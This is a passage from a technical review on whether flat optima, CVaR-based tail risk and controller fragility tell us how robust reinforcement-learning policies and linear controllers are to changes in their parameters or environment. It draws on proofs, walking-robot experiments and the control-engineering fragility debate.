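Full row rank is the right kind of condition for repairing step 5 when there is only one state and one action. Let $\sigma_{\min}$ be the smallest singular value of $J$. To first order, a suitable parameter shift of length $\|\delta\|/\sigma_{\min}$ or less can produce any small disturbance δ. Flatness within $E$ then covers every disturbance up to a certain size, which gives a lower bound:

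$$D \ge \sigma_{\min}E - O(E^2).$$

However, the printed proof never uses the rank condition. It repeats the first four steps of Lee and Yoon's argument and keeps their upper bound.

A lower bound is also necessary for the rest of the argument. Assumption B.3 states that the proxy reward is β-smooth, so its slope changes by at most β for each unit that the action moves. Lemma B.6 uses this to limit the slope of the expected reward. That reward is an average over the policy's random noise $Z$, and the reward for a single action can be steeper than the average. Lemma B.7 shows that the difference is at most $\beta\,\mathbb{E}\|Z\|$. Together, the lemmas limit the slope of the proxy reward at the mean action to

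$$G=\frac{\hat L}{D}+\frac{\beta D}{2}+\beta\,\mathbb{E}\|Z\|.$$

With $\hat L$ = 0.01, β = 1 and an average noise length of 0.1, the slope is at most 0.25 when $D$ = 0.1, but the limit rises to 10.1 when $D$ = 0.001, which is too loose to be much use. If we know only that $D$ is at most 0.1, it could still be 0.001. Setting $D = \sigma_{\min}E$ would solve this problem for small $E$.

Ackermann and colleagues use the slope to limit how often two similar replies receive very different proxy rewards. In the example, suppose a pair counts as sharp if its rewards differ by more than $K$ although the replies are at most $K$ apart. If the slope is at most 0.25, this can happen only when the noise moves at least one reply more than 0.75 from the mean. If the slope can be as high as 10.1, the argument rules nothing out. If the true reward changes gradually, sharp pairs are errors in the proxy, so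 making them rarer reduces one source of error. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that training could still settle in a region where the proxy is flat but wrong.

The repaired argument would be hard to apply to a walking robot. The rank condition would have to hold for a whole episode, meaning that one parameter shift would have to produce the right disturbance at all 1,000 steps. Because neighboring states are similar, the smallest singular value of the combined Jacobian could be close to zero, and the guaranteed radius would shrink with it.

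Smoothness is an even stronger assumption for a robot. The long-run value of an action takes the place of the reward for a reply, and Wang and colleagues showed that this value can be fractal when the motion is chaotic, in which case no finite β exists. If the value is merely very steep in places, β exists but may be so large that the limit on the slope is of little use. Assuming smoothness therefore excludes many of the sudden failures that claim B is about. Ackermann and colleagues note that the assumption is uncertain for language models too, because replies consist of discrete tokens and the distance between two replies is hard to define.

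### The same behavior with different weights

A second objection applies to flatness itself, whatever the proof. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, showed that two networks can compute the same function and differ enormously in flatness. The rescaled ReLU unit described earlier is an instance, and a controller with only two weights makes the arithmetic easy to follow:

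$$a = w_1 w_2 s.$$

Here $s$ is the distance from a target, and the product $w_1w_2$ is the *gain*. Suppose that each action simply adds to the distance, so that the next state is $s + a$. A gain of −0.5 then halves the error at every step. The weights 1 and −0.5 give this gain, and so do 100 and −0.005:

| | Weights 1 and −0.5 | Weights 100 and −0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Steady error under a constant push of 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
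| Largest change in gain if each weight moves by 0.01 | 0.015 | 1.0 |
| Largest change in gain if each weight moves by 0.0003 | 0.00045 | 0.03 |
| Distance to the nearest weights at which errors stop shrinking | 0.5 | 0.005 |

As with the rescaled ReLU unit, the two controllers tolerate disturbances equally well but differ in update stability. A shift of 0.01 in each weight can change the second controller's gain from −0.5 to +0.5, which makes the error grow by half at every step. An ordinary update, which moves each weight by about 0.0003, changes that controller's gain by up to 0.03, nearly 70 times as much as for the first controller.

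Dinh and colleagues prove the general version for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. For any minimum of the loss with nonzero curvature, rescaling the layers gives another network with identical outputs and an arbitrarily large maximum curvature. In the two-weight example, the curvature along $w_2$ is 10,000 times higher for the second controller. Flatness can also be defined as the volume of the region with nearly constant loss, but they show that this volume is infinite for every minimum with nonzero weights in both layers, so it cannot distinguish between these minima.

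The objection is less serious for Lee and Yoon's inequality, which includes the Jacobian, than for comparisons of policies by flatness alone. At $s$ = 1, the norm of the Jacobian is about 1.1 for the first controller and 100 for the second. Multiplying these norms by the distances in the last row of the table gives 0.56 and 0.50, so the larger Jacobian nearly compensates for the narrower region.

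Exact rescaling also requires an activation function for which multiplying a unit's input by a constant multiplies its output by a power of that constant (*Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks*, 2026). This holds for the ReLU networks of Rahn and colleagues but not for Lee and Yoon's tanh networks. However, a tanh unit is nearly linear for small inputs, so tanh networks with weights on very different scales can still behave almost identically.

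### Measuring distance by change in behavior

One way to cancel the effect of scale is to multiply curvature by the squared size of a layer's weights, as *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) does. In the two-weight example, the curvature along $w_2$ is 10,000 times higher for the second controller and $w_2^2$ is 10,000 times smaller, so the product is the same for both.

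A more general reply is to measure how much a parameter shift changes what the network does. Dinh and colleagues had already suggested that such a measure "should define the flatness". *Fisher SAM* (Kim, Li and colleagues, 2022) turned this idea into a training method, which uses the Fisher information matrix $F$ to limit the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the network's outputs before and after the shift. Mani and colleagues later built SHAPO on the same idea.

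If the two-weight controller's action has random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, then at state $s$ = 1 a divergence of 0.01 corresponds to a change of about 0.014 in the gain, whichever pair of weights produced it. The neighborhoods of the two controllers therefore contain the same behaviors, so the controllers are equally flat by this measure.

Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig (2023), in *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization*, give a different answer to Dinh and colleagues. They show that flatness does not depend on the choice of coordinates if one converts the measure of distance along with the parameters, whatever measure is used, including ordinary distance. But their result concerns one network described in two coordinate systems, while the controllers in the table are two different points in a single coordinate system, a case they leave for future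 work. Comparing the flatness of those controllers requires a measure of distance that reflects behavior.

The Fisher measure has practical limits. Doubling $w_1$ and halving $w_2$ leaves the gain unchanged, so small shifts in one direction have a Fisher distance of zero. The matrix $F$ then has no inverse, which Fisher SAM needs to compute its shift. The usual remedy is to add a small constant to the diagonal of $F$, but Kristiadi and colleagues point out that the result no longer measures only changes in the output distribution. The constant applies to the weights themselves, so their scale matters again to some extent. Fisher SAM also works only for models that output probabilities, as *Monge SAM* (2025) notes. For a deterministic TD3 policy, one would have to measure the change in the action directly.

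Flatness is much closer to claim B when it is measured by changes in behavior. For a Gaussian policy with fixed, independent noise of standard deviation σ on each action component, the divergence in a state is the squared shift of the mean action divided by 2σ². If the network could shift its actions freely in every state, flatness in this sense would be tolerance of action disturbances that depend on the state. The limit on the size of these disturbances would apply to the average over visited states, so a large disturbance in a rarely visited state would count for little.

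But the same change removes the connection to training. An optimizer moves the weights, and the controller with weights 100 and −0.005 is more likely to fail after its next update. A measure that rates both controllers as equally flat therefore cannot predict which of them will collapse. If a measure does separate them, the difference it reflects has no effect once the weights are frozen.

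## What low tail risk guarantees, and against which changes

Low tail risk, meaning that even the worst returns are fairly good, is another property that might carry over to deployment. It is usually measured by conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average of the worst fraction α of outcomes. CVaR also equals the lowest mean return under a definite set of changes, so a high CVaR guarantees a mean return at least that high under any of them. The set of changes depends on what varied between the measured returns.

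### The worst outcomes as a worst case

Suppose that outcome $i$ has return $y_i$ and probability $p_i$. An imagined adversary replaces these probabilities with new ones, $q_i$, to make the mean return as low as possible. The only restriction is that no outcome may become more than 1/α times as likely as before. The *dual form* of CVaR states that

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Y)=\min_q \sum_i q_i y_i, \qquad 0\le q_i\le \frac{p_i}{\alpha}, \qquad \sum_i q_i=1.$$

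The adversary lowers the mean most by raising the probability of the worst outcome to its limit, then that of the next worst, and so on until the new probabilities add up to one. Any other choice leaves some probability on a better outcome while a worse one is below its limit, and moving that probability to the worse outcome would lower the mean. Before the change, the outcomes that the adversary keeps had a total probability of α (counting only part of the last one if necessary). Each now counts 1/α times as much, so the new mean is the average of the worst fraction α.

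Here is an invented example for a walking robot, with α = 0.1:

| Outcome | Return | Original probability | Adversary's limit | Adversary's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls at once | 200 | 2% | 20% | 20% |
| Trips halfway | 1,500 | 5% | 50% | 50% |
| Walks slowly | 2,500 | 13% | 100% | 30% |
| Walks normally | 3,000 | 80% | 100% | 0% |
| Slips on ice | 100 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The original mean is 2,804. The adversary lowers it to 0.2 × 200 + 0.5 × 1,500 + 0.3 × 2,500 = 1,540. Averaging the worst 10% directly also gives (0.02 × 200 + 0.05 × 1,500 + 0.03 × 2,500) / 0.1 = 1,540.

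If no outcome becomes more than ten times as likely in deployment, the mean return will be at least 1,540, although single episodes can still go badly. This guarantee does not cover slipping on ice if the robot never did so before deployment, because multiplying a probability of zero by ten still gives zero. If every deployed episode took place on ice, the mean would be 100.

### Reweighting the environment's randomness

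When a robot runs many episodes with fixed weights, each outcome is a whole trajectory, and the adversary can change how often the environment's random events occur. The standard model of such problems is a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. *Robustness and risk-sensitivity in Markov decision processes* (Osogami, 2012) considers an adversary that can raise any of these probabilities by up to a factor of 1/α at every step. It shows that planning against this adversary is equivalent to minimizing an *iterated* CVaR of the total cost, which applies CVaR to the last step, then to the result at the step before, and so on back to the start.

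Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, gave the adversary one budget, η, for the whole trajectory. Let $\delta_t$ be the factor by which it changes the probability of the transition at step $t$. Their Proposition 1 states that, for the total discounted cost $C$,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{1/\eta}(C)=\sup_{\delta_1,\dots,\delta_T}\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}[C] \qquad \text{with} \qquad \delta_1\delta_2\cdots\delta_T\le\eta \ \text{ on every trajectory},$$

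where $\hat P$ stands for the changed probabilities. With costs, the worst outcomes are the highest, so the adversary maximizes.

The proof uses the fact that a trajectory's probability is the product of its transition probabilities, so the adversary multiplies it by the product of the factors. This product lies between 0 and η and averages to one, as the dual form requires. Equality requires an adversary whose factors can depend on the whole history, but in the printed version they depend only on the current state and time. This restriction cannot increase the damage, so CVaR still bounds the cost. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (Godbout and Durand, 2025) gives the exact version, which reweights whole histories.

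The two adversaries can produce very different expected costs. Suppose a robot takes two risky steps, each with a 10% chance of a stumble that costs 1,000. With α = 0.1, Osogami's adversary can make both stumbles certain, which raises the expected cost to 2,000. With a single budget of ten, the expected cost cannot exceed 1,100, because the worst 10% of trajectories are the 1% with two stumbles and another 9% with one.

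A single budget leads to less timid policies, but a lasting change in the environment can use it up quickly. Suppose wear makes a bad transition 5% more likely at every step. A trajectory with 47 such transitions can become 9.9 times as likely as before, and with 48 the increase can exceed a budget of ten. In *Walker2D*, 48 steps take less than 0.4 seconds. Lower friction or a heavier torso also acts at every step, so the theorem is poorly suited to such changes even when they only alter the probabilities of events that already occur.

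In a deterministic environment, the adversary has no probabilities to reweight. Rahn and colleagues ran tests with no randomness within an episode. The CVaR across repeated episodes therefore equals the ordinary return at every α and guarantees nothing about a changed environment.

Chow and colleagues also proposed an algorithm for finding the policy with the best CVaR. Godbout and Durand recount that Hau and colleagues later found a case where the algorithm returns a suboptimal policy. The error comes from how the algorithm splits the problem into steps and does not affect the dual form.

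### Reweighting minibatches

For returns across updates, the random quantity is the draw $X$ that the update uses, such as a minibatch. If $P$ is its distribution, the dual form becomes

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\mathcal R(\theta))=\min_{Q\,\le\, P/\alpha}\ \mathbb{E}_{X\sim Q}\big[R(u(\theta,X))\big].$$

The adversary can make unlucky minibatches more common but cannot alter friction, mass or the sensors, because these are part of the function $R$, which is the same for every $Q$.

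This supports claim A. The walking policy from the earlier example fell after 5% of updates and had a 10% CVaR of 1,750. If the unlucky minibatches became ten times as common, half of all updates would lead to a fall, and the mean return after the next update would still be 1,750. Rahn and colleagues' CVaR rejection rule keeps this floor from dropping quickly.

The guarantee covers only the next update, with the same step size and the same kind of data. If training continues on a new surface, the stored experience fills with transitions the robot has never seen. Minibatches containing these transitions had zero probability when the CVaR was estimated, so the guarantee does not cover them.

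Claim B concerns $R(\theta,\omega_1)$, the return of a deployed robot with the old weights θ in a new environment $\omega_1$, such as a slippery floor. The post-update CVaR limits the average of $R(\theta',\omega_0)$, the return of updated weights θ′ in the nominal environment $\omega_0$. The dual form places no limit on $R(\theta,\omega_1)$, so linking the two returns requires an additional assumption, such as the sensitive dynamics discussed earlier.

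This conclusion also holds for PPO. Its updates use fresh data, so the environment's randomness can affect which update the policy receives, but the updated policy still only has to walk in the nominal environment.

A guarantee about friction would require varying friction between episodes and calculating CVaR across them. The adversary could then make slippery floors more common, but no more slippery than the worst floor in training. *Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies a similar idea to uncertainty about transition probabilities. In a coin-toss task and an inventory task, policies trained with CVaR over this uncertainty had lower costs in altered environments than policies trained with the mean over it. In the coin-toss task, the paper's method also had a lower worst-case cost than iterated CVaR alone during most of the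 20 training stages.

### Changes that never occurred in training

Neither guarantee covers events that had zero probability in the original measurements. A risk-averse policy may still cope with them, as one did in an experiment by Chow and colleagues. They simulated a vehicle crossing a 64 × 53 grid with 80 obstacles. Each move had a 5% chance of going in a random direction, and hitting an obstacle ended the mission. They trained one policy to minimize the mean cost and another to minimize CVaR at α = 0.11. They then made 20 altered maps by moving each obstacle to a neighboring cell with probability ½, and ran each policy 400 times across these maps.

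The risk-neutral policy failed in more than 120 runs and the risk-averse policy in five. On successful runs, the risk-averse policy's average cost was 4% higher (18.9 against 18.1). The theorem does not cover this test, because an obstacle could now be in a cell that had always been free. The risk-averse policy probably did well because it kept more distance from obstacles, so moving an obstacle by one cell rarely blocked its path. The training map already contained a danger of the same kind, so the policy had a reason to keep that distance.

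In *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Foffano, Russo and Proutiere (2025) try to go beyond the recorded experience by training a diffusion model to generate whole trajectories and steering it toward those with low rewards. The policy then learns from these trajectories, some of which come from parts of the environment it has not explored. Foffano and colleagues report that their method consistently beats existing ones when the physics of simulated robots changes. But the dual form now applies to trajectories that the diffusion model can produce. If the model never produces a slip on ice, or produces an unrealistic one, CVaR gives no guarantee about real ice.

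### A bound for disturbed physics and sensors

Ying, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via Constraining Conditional Value-at-Risk*, derived a bound that does not require the new events to have occurred in training. Let $J$ be the expected discounted return in the training environment $\mathcal M$ or the changed environment $\hat{\mathcal M}$, and let $V(s)$ be the expected return from state $s$ in training. Then

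$$\big|J_{\mathcal M}-J_{\hat{\mathcal M}}\big|\le \frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,D\,\Big(\max_s V(s)-\min_s V(s)\Big).$$

$D$ is the largest share of transition probability that the change moves for any state and action. Their bound for disturbed observations contains the same range of values, plus a term for the largest reward. A policy with a smaller gap in value between its best and worst states therefore has a lower guaranteed limit on its loss under either disturbance.

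The limit is very loose, though. With γ = 0.99, the factor in front is 198, so moving 1% of the probability allows a loss of almost twice the range of values. In a deterministic simulator, a slightly heavier robot can reach a slightly different next state, which moves all the probability and makes $D$ equal to 1 however small the difference.

Ying and colleagues also do not constrain the range itself, because focusing on the worst state could make the policy too pessimistic and that state's value is hard to estimate. Their algorithm, CPPO, adds to PPO a requirement that the CVaR of episode returns stay above a threshold. They prove that this also keeps the CVaR of the starting states' values above the threshold. However, the bound depends on the worst of all states, including those in which the robot has almost fallen, and the constraint does not limit how low the values of those states can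 be.

The CPPO study trained ten policies per method on each of five simulated robots, then changed the robots' mass or added noise to their observations. CPPO's clearest advantages were on the swimmer and the hopper. Its returns on these robots were already higher than PPO's before any disturbance, by 50% on the swimmer (182.5 against 122.0) and 15% on the hopper (3,145 against 2,726). Its lead under disturbance could therefore partly reflect a better policy overall. The study reports the disturbance results only as curves, so it is hard to compare how much of its original return each method kept.

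PG-CMDP, an older method based on CVaR, lost little under the same disturbances, but its returns were already low. It averaged 7 on the ant, compared with 3,372 for PPO, and 597 on Walker2d, compared with 2,946 for PPO. The bound explains this pattern, since a policy that does badly from every state has a narrow range of values. So a small loss under disturbance does not show that a policy is useful.

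### Risk-averse walking robots

In *Learning Risk-Aware Quadrupedal Locomotion using Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Schneider, Frey and colleagues (2023) trained a controller with an adjustable risk setting for ANYmal, a four-legged robot. The critic predicts a distribution of returns, and the risk setting determines how much weight the bad outcomes get. The main version uses the Wang metric, which reweights the whole distribution, whereas CVaR ignores everything above its cutoff. In simulation, the CVaR version earned the lowest return of the distributional variants. Schneider and colleagues suggest that discarding part of the distribution made training less stable, though they trained each variant only once.

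On an obstacle course in simulation, the risk-averse setting descended steep stairs safely on every attempt, while the risk-seeking setting usually fell. The risk-averse robot refused to climb a 55 cm barrier or step into an 85 cm pit. Schneider and colleagues then ordered the real robot to walk up steps at 1.2 meters per second. The percentages they report correspond to these counts:

| Risk setting | 27 cm step: refused / failed / climbed | 41 cm step: refused / failed / climbed |
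|---|---|---|
| Averse | 2 / 4 / 2 | 6 / 1 / 0 |
| Neutral | 1 / 6 / 1 | 0 / 7 / 0 |
| Seeking | 0 / 3 / 5 | 0 / 7 / 0 |

Over both steps, the risk-averse robot had five failed attempts in 15 tries, compared with 13 for the neutral setting and ten for the risk-seeking one. It avoided failure mostly by refusing to climb. When it did attempt the lower step, it failed four times out of six, while the risk-seeking robot failed three times out of eight. Refusing can be the right choice in front of a dangerous obstacle, but it would not help a robot that has already started to slip.

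In *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion*, Zeng and Dixit (2025) tested a wider range of changes. They trained five versions of PPO with a CVaR constraint, at levels from α = 0.05 to 0.75, and compared them with ordinary PPO. All policies learned on flat ground, with some random variation in joint gain, joint damping and observation noise. Zeng and Dixit used ten seeds per version and ran every policy in 1,000 parallel simulations of each new environment.

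Stronger risk aversion helped with drifting velocity readings, commands delayed by 0.05 seconds, rough ground and pushes. With drift or delays, the policies at α = 0.05 had nearly twice the mean return and CVaR of ordinary PPO. A moderate α of 0.25 was best with altered friction and with observations randomly replaced by old ones. Ordinary PPO was best on a 20-degree slope and with a wide range of joint gains. Zeng and Dixit say this is because those two environments were the closest to training, but the training ground was flat and the gains varied only from 22 to 27, compared with 10 to 50 in the test.

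Training included no delays, pushes or rough ground, so the dual form cannot guarantee the gains under those conditions. The policies may have learned a more cautious gait that also tolerates them. If caution also kept the gait stable after small changes to the weights, that would support claim B, but Zeng and Dixit did not measure returns after alternative updates.

They also tested three policies on a real Unitree Go2 robot, walking over a ramp and over artificial grass with soft cones hidden underneath:

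| Policy | Success on ramp | Success on grass | Reward per second on ramp | Reward per second on grass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.05 | 55% | 85% | 0.95 | 1.01 |
| α = 0.25 | 70% | 60% | 1.32 | 1.14 |
| Ordinary PPO | 30% | 55% | 1.18 | 1.09 |

The most cautious policy stayed upright most often on the grass, but its steps were sometimes too short to get it up the ramp. At full speed, it could also stop moving when a hidden cone trapped one of its feet. Five of these six success rates do not correspond to a whole number of successes in the 15 trials that Zeng and Dixit describe. With so few trials, some of the differences could also be due to chance.

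### Choosing how cautious to be

No single level of caution was best in all these tests. Safety filters with a fixed CVaR level can become too cautious among many moving obstacles, according to *DiffCVaR* (2026). Other navigation methods adjust the level during deployment in response to signals such as an approaching obstacle. *Preference-Augmented Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Navigation* (2026) notes that these signals may miss risks when the robot cannot observe everything around it.

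Caution may also reduce return when nothing has changed, though the reduction can be hard to measure. In *Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation* (2026), training against an adversary that alters the transitions improved returns under large changes. Without any change, the average return fell from 0.366 to between 0.33 and 0.35. But the experiment used only three seeds, and at one setting the reported spread was 0.236, far larger than this drop.

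Zeng and Dixit let the robot choose among its policies by trying them and favoring those that earned the most reward. On flat ground and on the ramp, it settled on the policy with the highest reward within about two minutes. On the grass, it stopped using the α = 0.05 policy, which had the highest success rate there, because the other two earned more reward per second. Zeng and Dixit acknowledge the limitation that the selection uses the training reward, so it does not favor a safer policy that earns less.

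## Robust controllers with fragile parameters in control engineering

In the late 1990s, control engineers argued over whether a controller that tolerates changes in the system it controls also tolerates changes in its own coefficients, a question close to claim B. They worked mostly with linear systems, where one can calculate the answer, and for one kind of change the link between the two tolerances is exact.

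### Plants, loops and margins

Engineers call the system under control the *plant*. The controller measures the plant's output and sends back a command, so the two form a *closed loop*. If both are linear, each has a *transfer function*, which describes its response to signals of every frequency and is usually a ratio of polynomials in a variable *s*. For a plant $G(s)$ and a controller $K(s)$, the loop is stable if every solution of

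$$1+G(s)K(s)=0$$

has a negative real part, because disturbances then die out. (This assumes that no unstable factor cancels in the product.)

Stability here depends only on the product of $G$ and $K$. Making either the controller or the plant 10% stronger turns $GK$ into $1.1\,GK$, so the two changes have the same effect on stability. This also holds for proportional changes that vary with frequency, such as a delay.

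The *gain margin* is the range of factors by which one can multiply the strength of the loop without making it unstable. The *phase margin* is the extra lag the loop can have before it becomes unstable, measured at the frequency where a signal returns around the loop at its original size. If that frequency is one cycle per second, a phase margin of 36 degrees allows an extra delay of a tenth of a second.

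The plant at the center of the debate, with one possible controller, shows how this works:

$$G(s)=\frac{s-1}{(s-2)(s+1)}, \qquad K(s)=\frac{12(s+1)}{s-7}.$$

Left alone, this plant runs away in proportion to $e^{2t}$. If we multiply the loop's gain by *k* and cancel the factor $s+1$, the stability condition becomes

$$s^2+(12k-9)\,s+(14-12k)=0.$$

Both solutions have negative real parts exactly when both brackets are positive, so *k* must lie between 0.75 and about 1.17. A weaker loop cannot stabilize the unstable plant, and a stronger one overcorrects because the plant at first responds in the wrong direction. The same limits apply whether *k* describes a change in the controller or in the plant.

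### An optimal controller with almost no margin

Keel and Bhattacharyya (1997), in *Robust, fragile, or optimal?*, showed by examples that standard methods for designing optimal or robust controllers can produce fragile ones, which lose stability after minute changes to their own coefficients. Moreira and Basilio (2007), in *Fragility problem revisited*, later reworked several of these examples. The best known uses the plant above, and its design goal was to let the gain rise as far as possible before the loop became unstable. The published controller was

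$$K(s)=\frac{379s^6+39383s^5+192306s^4+382993s^3+383284s^2+192175s+38582}{3s^6-328s^5-38048s^4-179760s^3-314330s^2-239911s-67626}.$$

At zero frequency, the product $GK$ is about −0.285. It reaches the critical value of −1 only when the gain is 3.5 times its design value, so the controller meets its goal. But the loop also becomes unstable if the gain falls below 0.9992 of its design value, and the phase margin is only 0.17 degrees. At ten cycles per second, a lag of that size would be a delay of 47 microseconds.

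This controller tolerates a plant with more than three times the expected gain, but not one with a gain 0.1% lower than expected. The same limits apply to the controller's own gain, so the example does not show a controller that is robust to changes in the plant but fragile to equivalent changes in itself. The design criterion covered only increases in gain, and the controller is fragile to decreases in either gain. Keel and Bhattacharyya observed that their fragile designs usually had very poor gain and phase margins, which is consistent with this explanation.

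### The replies

Mäkilä objected that the problem was already well known, that the examples were badly chosen, that a different optimization criterion would fix the problem, and that a different implementation would too. Keel and Bhattacharyya disagreed with all four objections in a reply printed with his comment, *Comments on "Robust, fragile, or optimal?"* (Mäkilä, Keel and Bhattacharyya, 1998). They later wrote a tutorial on the subject, *Robustness and fragility of high order controllers* (Keel and Bhattacharyya, 2016).

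For the example above, later calculations favor the objection about criteria. In *Fragility and robustness puzzles* (Mäkilä, 1999), Mäkilä also found that the published controller contained a numerical error, but the corrected version was nearly as fragile. Moreira and Basilio explain that raising the upper gain limit of this plant pushes the lower limit toward one. They compared the optimal controller with others for the same plant:

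| Controller | Gain can be multiplied by | Phase margin | Change tolerated in every coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal for the upper gain limit, as published | 0.9992 to 3.5 | 0.17° | 0.038% |
| The same, corrected and simplified | 0.9965 to 3.5 | not given | 0.14% |
| Arbitrary design by Keel and Bhattacharyya | 0.794 to 1.252 | 9.9° | 11.2% |
| Optimal for additive errors in the plant model (the worked example above) | 0.75 to 1.167 | 10.2° | 7.7% |
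| Optimal for gain and phase together | 0.751 to 1.498 | 19.2° | 14.2% |

Keel and Bhattacharyya used their arbitrary controller to show that a non-optimal design could be far less fragile than an optimal one. The controller in the last row does better than the arbitrary one on every measure, and it was also designed by optimization, using a criterion that accounts for both gain and phase. He, Rao and colleagues (2011), in *Fragility and robustness of the control system*, also blame fragility on design criteria that leave out stability margins.

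The other dispute was over how to measure a controller's tolerance to coefficient changes. Keel and Bhattacharyya divided the length of the smallest destabilizing change by the length of the coefficient vector. For a magnetic suspension controller, this gave a tolerance of about 10<sup>−13</sup> percent. But the controller's coefficients range in size from about 1,500 to almost 10<sup>18</sup>, so the largest ones dominate the divisor. The smallest destabilizing change was almost entirely an 80% reduction in one coefficient, whose value was 1,468. When Moreira and Basilio let every coefficient vary independently by up to the same percentage, the controller tolerated changes of up to 6.58%.

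*The robustness of H-infinity control* (Marques, 1999) reports a similar result on a real robot arm. Marques designed a controller that was fragile by the 1997 measure, but it worked on the arm, and so did a version with a perturbation of 200%. The 1997 measure therefore exaggerated fragility in some cases, but the main example is fragile even by the more generous measure, which allows changes of only 0.038%.

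### From coefficients to the plant

The table also contains a result in the direction of claim B. Suppose a loop stays stable when every coefficient of its controller varies by up to a fraction *r*. One permitted change is to raise all the numerator's coefficients by *r* and lower all the denominator's by *r*, which multiplies the controller's gain by $(1+r)/(1-r)$. The reverse change divides it by the same factor. The loop must therefore also tolerate any plant whose gain lies between

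$$\frac{1-r}{1+r} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

times its design value. For *r* = 10%, that range is from 0.82 to 1.22. Here, tolerance of changes to the controller's parameters guarantees tolerance of a change in the plant.

The converse nearly holds in these examples. For the arbitrary controller, an upper gain limit of 1.252 implies that *r* can be at most 11.2%. This matches the tolerance Moreira and Basilio found, so no other combination of coefficient changes did more harm than a plain change in gain. For the corrected optimal controller, the gain limit alone would have allowed 0.18%, slightly more than the actual tolerance, so some other combination was slightly worse.

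The guarantee covers only the plant's gain, so engineers must calculate the limits on other parameters separately. In the worked example, the 2 in the plant's denominator sets how fast the uncontrolled plant diverges. The loop stays stable if that number rises to almost 5 but becomes unstable if it falls below 1.71, so this controller fails to stabilize a plant that is somewhat *less* unstable.

### Fragility that the margins do not show

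A controller with good margins can still be sensitive to rounding errors, depending on the form in which it is stored. In *Optimal Finite-Precision Controller and Filter Implementations Using Floating-Point Arithmetic*, Whidborne and Gu (2002) wrote one digital controller in several mathematically equivalent forms, which all have the same transfer function and therefore the same margins. But an index of how strongly rounding errors affect the closed loop ranged from 5,300 to 2.3 × 10<sup>10</sup> across these forms. The index is a squared quantity, so the corresponding limit on the effect of rounding differs by a factor of about 2,100.

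This is the parametrization objection from the discussion of flatness, and it matters in practice here because computers store the coefficients with limited precision. *Fragility and robustness* (Paattilammi and Mäkilä, 1999), a case study of a paper machine, advises engineers to avoid certain fragile forms even when the design method is good. It also warns that common rules of thumb for robust design can miss fragility.

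Some designs magnify small errors in either the plant or the controller. *Maximizing the Closed Loop Asymptotic Decay Rate for the Two-Mass-Spring Control Problem* concerns two masses joined by a spring. The optimal controller makes disturbances die out as fast as possible by placing all six roots of the closed-loop characteristic equation at −0.7746. Rounding the controller's coefficients to five significant digits scatters the roots and moves the slowest to a real part of −0.662. The loop remains stable, but its asymptotic decay rate falls by about 15%.

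This is because a small error ε in the equation moves a sixfold solution by roughly $\varepsilon^{1/6}$, so an error of 10<sup>−5</sup> moves it by about 0.15. The equation combines the coefficients of plant and controller, so a slightly wrong spring constant can scatter the solutions just as rounding does. Optimization has made the system sensitive to changes in both the plant and the controller. Sensitive dynamics may do the same for walking robots.

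### Controllers that stabilize many plants

A controller can be robust to a wide range of plants and still have no room for error in its own parameters. Suppose a plant follows $x_{t+1}=ax_t+bu_t$, where $x$ is the state, $u$ is the command, and $a$ and $b$ are unknown. An engineer tries $u=-0.5x$ once and finds that the state shrinks to a fifth of its value, so $a-0.5b=0.2$. A gain of −0.5 stabilizes every plant that satisfies this equation, however large $b$ is. But with a gain of −0.49, each step multiplies the state by $0.2+0.01b$, so the state grows whenever $b$ is above 80.

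Li, Shakouri and Camlibel (2025), in *Fragility Analysis of Data-Driven Feedback Gains*, prove in general that if the set of plants consistent with the data is unbounded, a gain that stabilizes all of them has a guaranteed tolerance of zero. Each plant stays stable under some small change in the gain, but no nonzero bound on the change guarantees stability for all of them.

Less extreme uncertainty also reduces the tolerance. For a simple two-state plant, the best gain had a guaranteed tolerance of 0.667 when the designer knew the plant exactly, but only 0.087 when the designer had just four time steps of noisy data. In simulations of a fighter aircraft, the average tolerance fell from 2.98 toward zero as the noise in the data increased.

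These results show that tolerance of changes in the plant does not imply tolerance of changes in the controller. They do not refute Claim B, which concerns the converse. They also do not contradict the exact link for proportional changes, because *a* and *b* change together in this set of plants and their effects cancel. If *b* alone rises by 2% from 200, the loop becomes unstable, just as it does when the controller's gain rises by 2%.

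### Sharp cost landscapes

*Linear quadratic Gaussian* (LQG) control is closer to reinforcement learning because it minimizes an average penalty. The controller receives noisy measurements of a linear plant, and the penalty grows with the size of the state and the commands. Engineers have long known that an arbitrarily small error in the plant model can make an optimal LQG controller fail.

In *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers*, Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues (2026) studied a variant of the classic example of this fragility. They computed the controller from an estimate of how strongly the plant responds to commands, and measured how sharply the cost rises when the estimate is wrong. The curvature of the cost is proportional to $\sigma^{-3/2}$, where σ sets both the measurement noise and the penalty on commands, so reducing σ by a factor of 100 makes the curvature 1,000 times larger.

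In this example, a sharp landscape does mean low tolerance of changes in the plant. Whether the estimate is off by 1% or was right and the plant later changed by 1%, the mismatch is the same, so the cost exceeds the best achievable for the actual plant by nearly the same amount. This supports claim B, but only for a controller whose one adjustable parameter corresponds to a property of the plant. Most weights in a neural network don't correspond to any such property.

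Lee and colleagues also prove that a sharper landscape makes a good controller harder to learn. With enough data, the excess cost that no algorithm can avoid is proportional to the curvature and inversely proportional to the number of recorded trajectories.

### Neural networks

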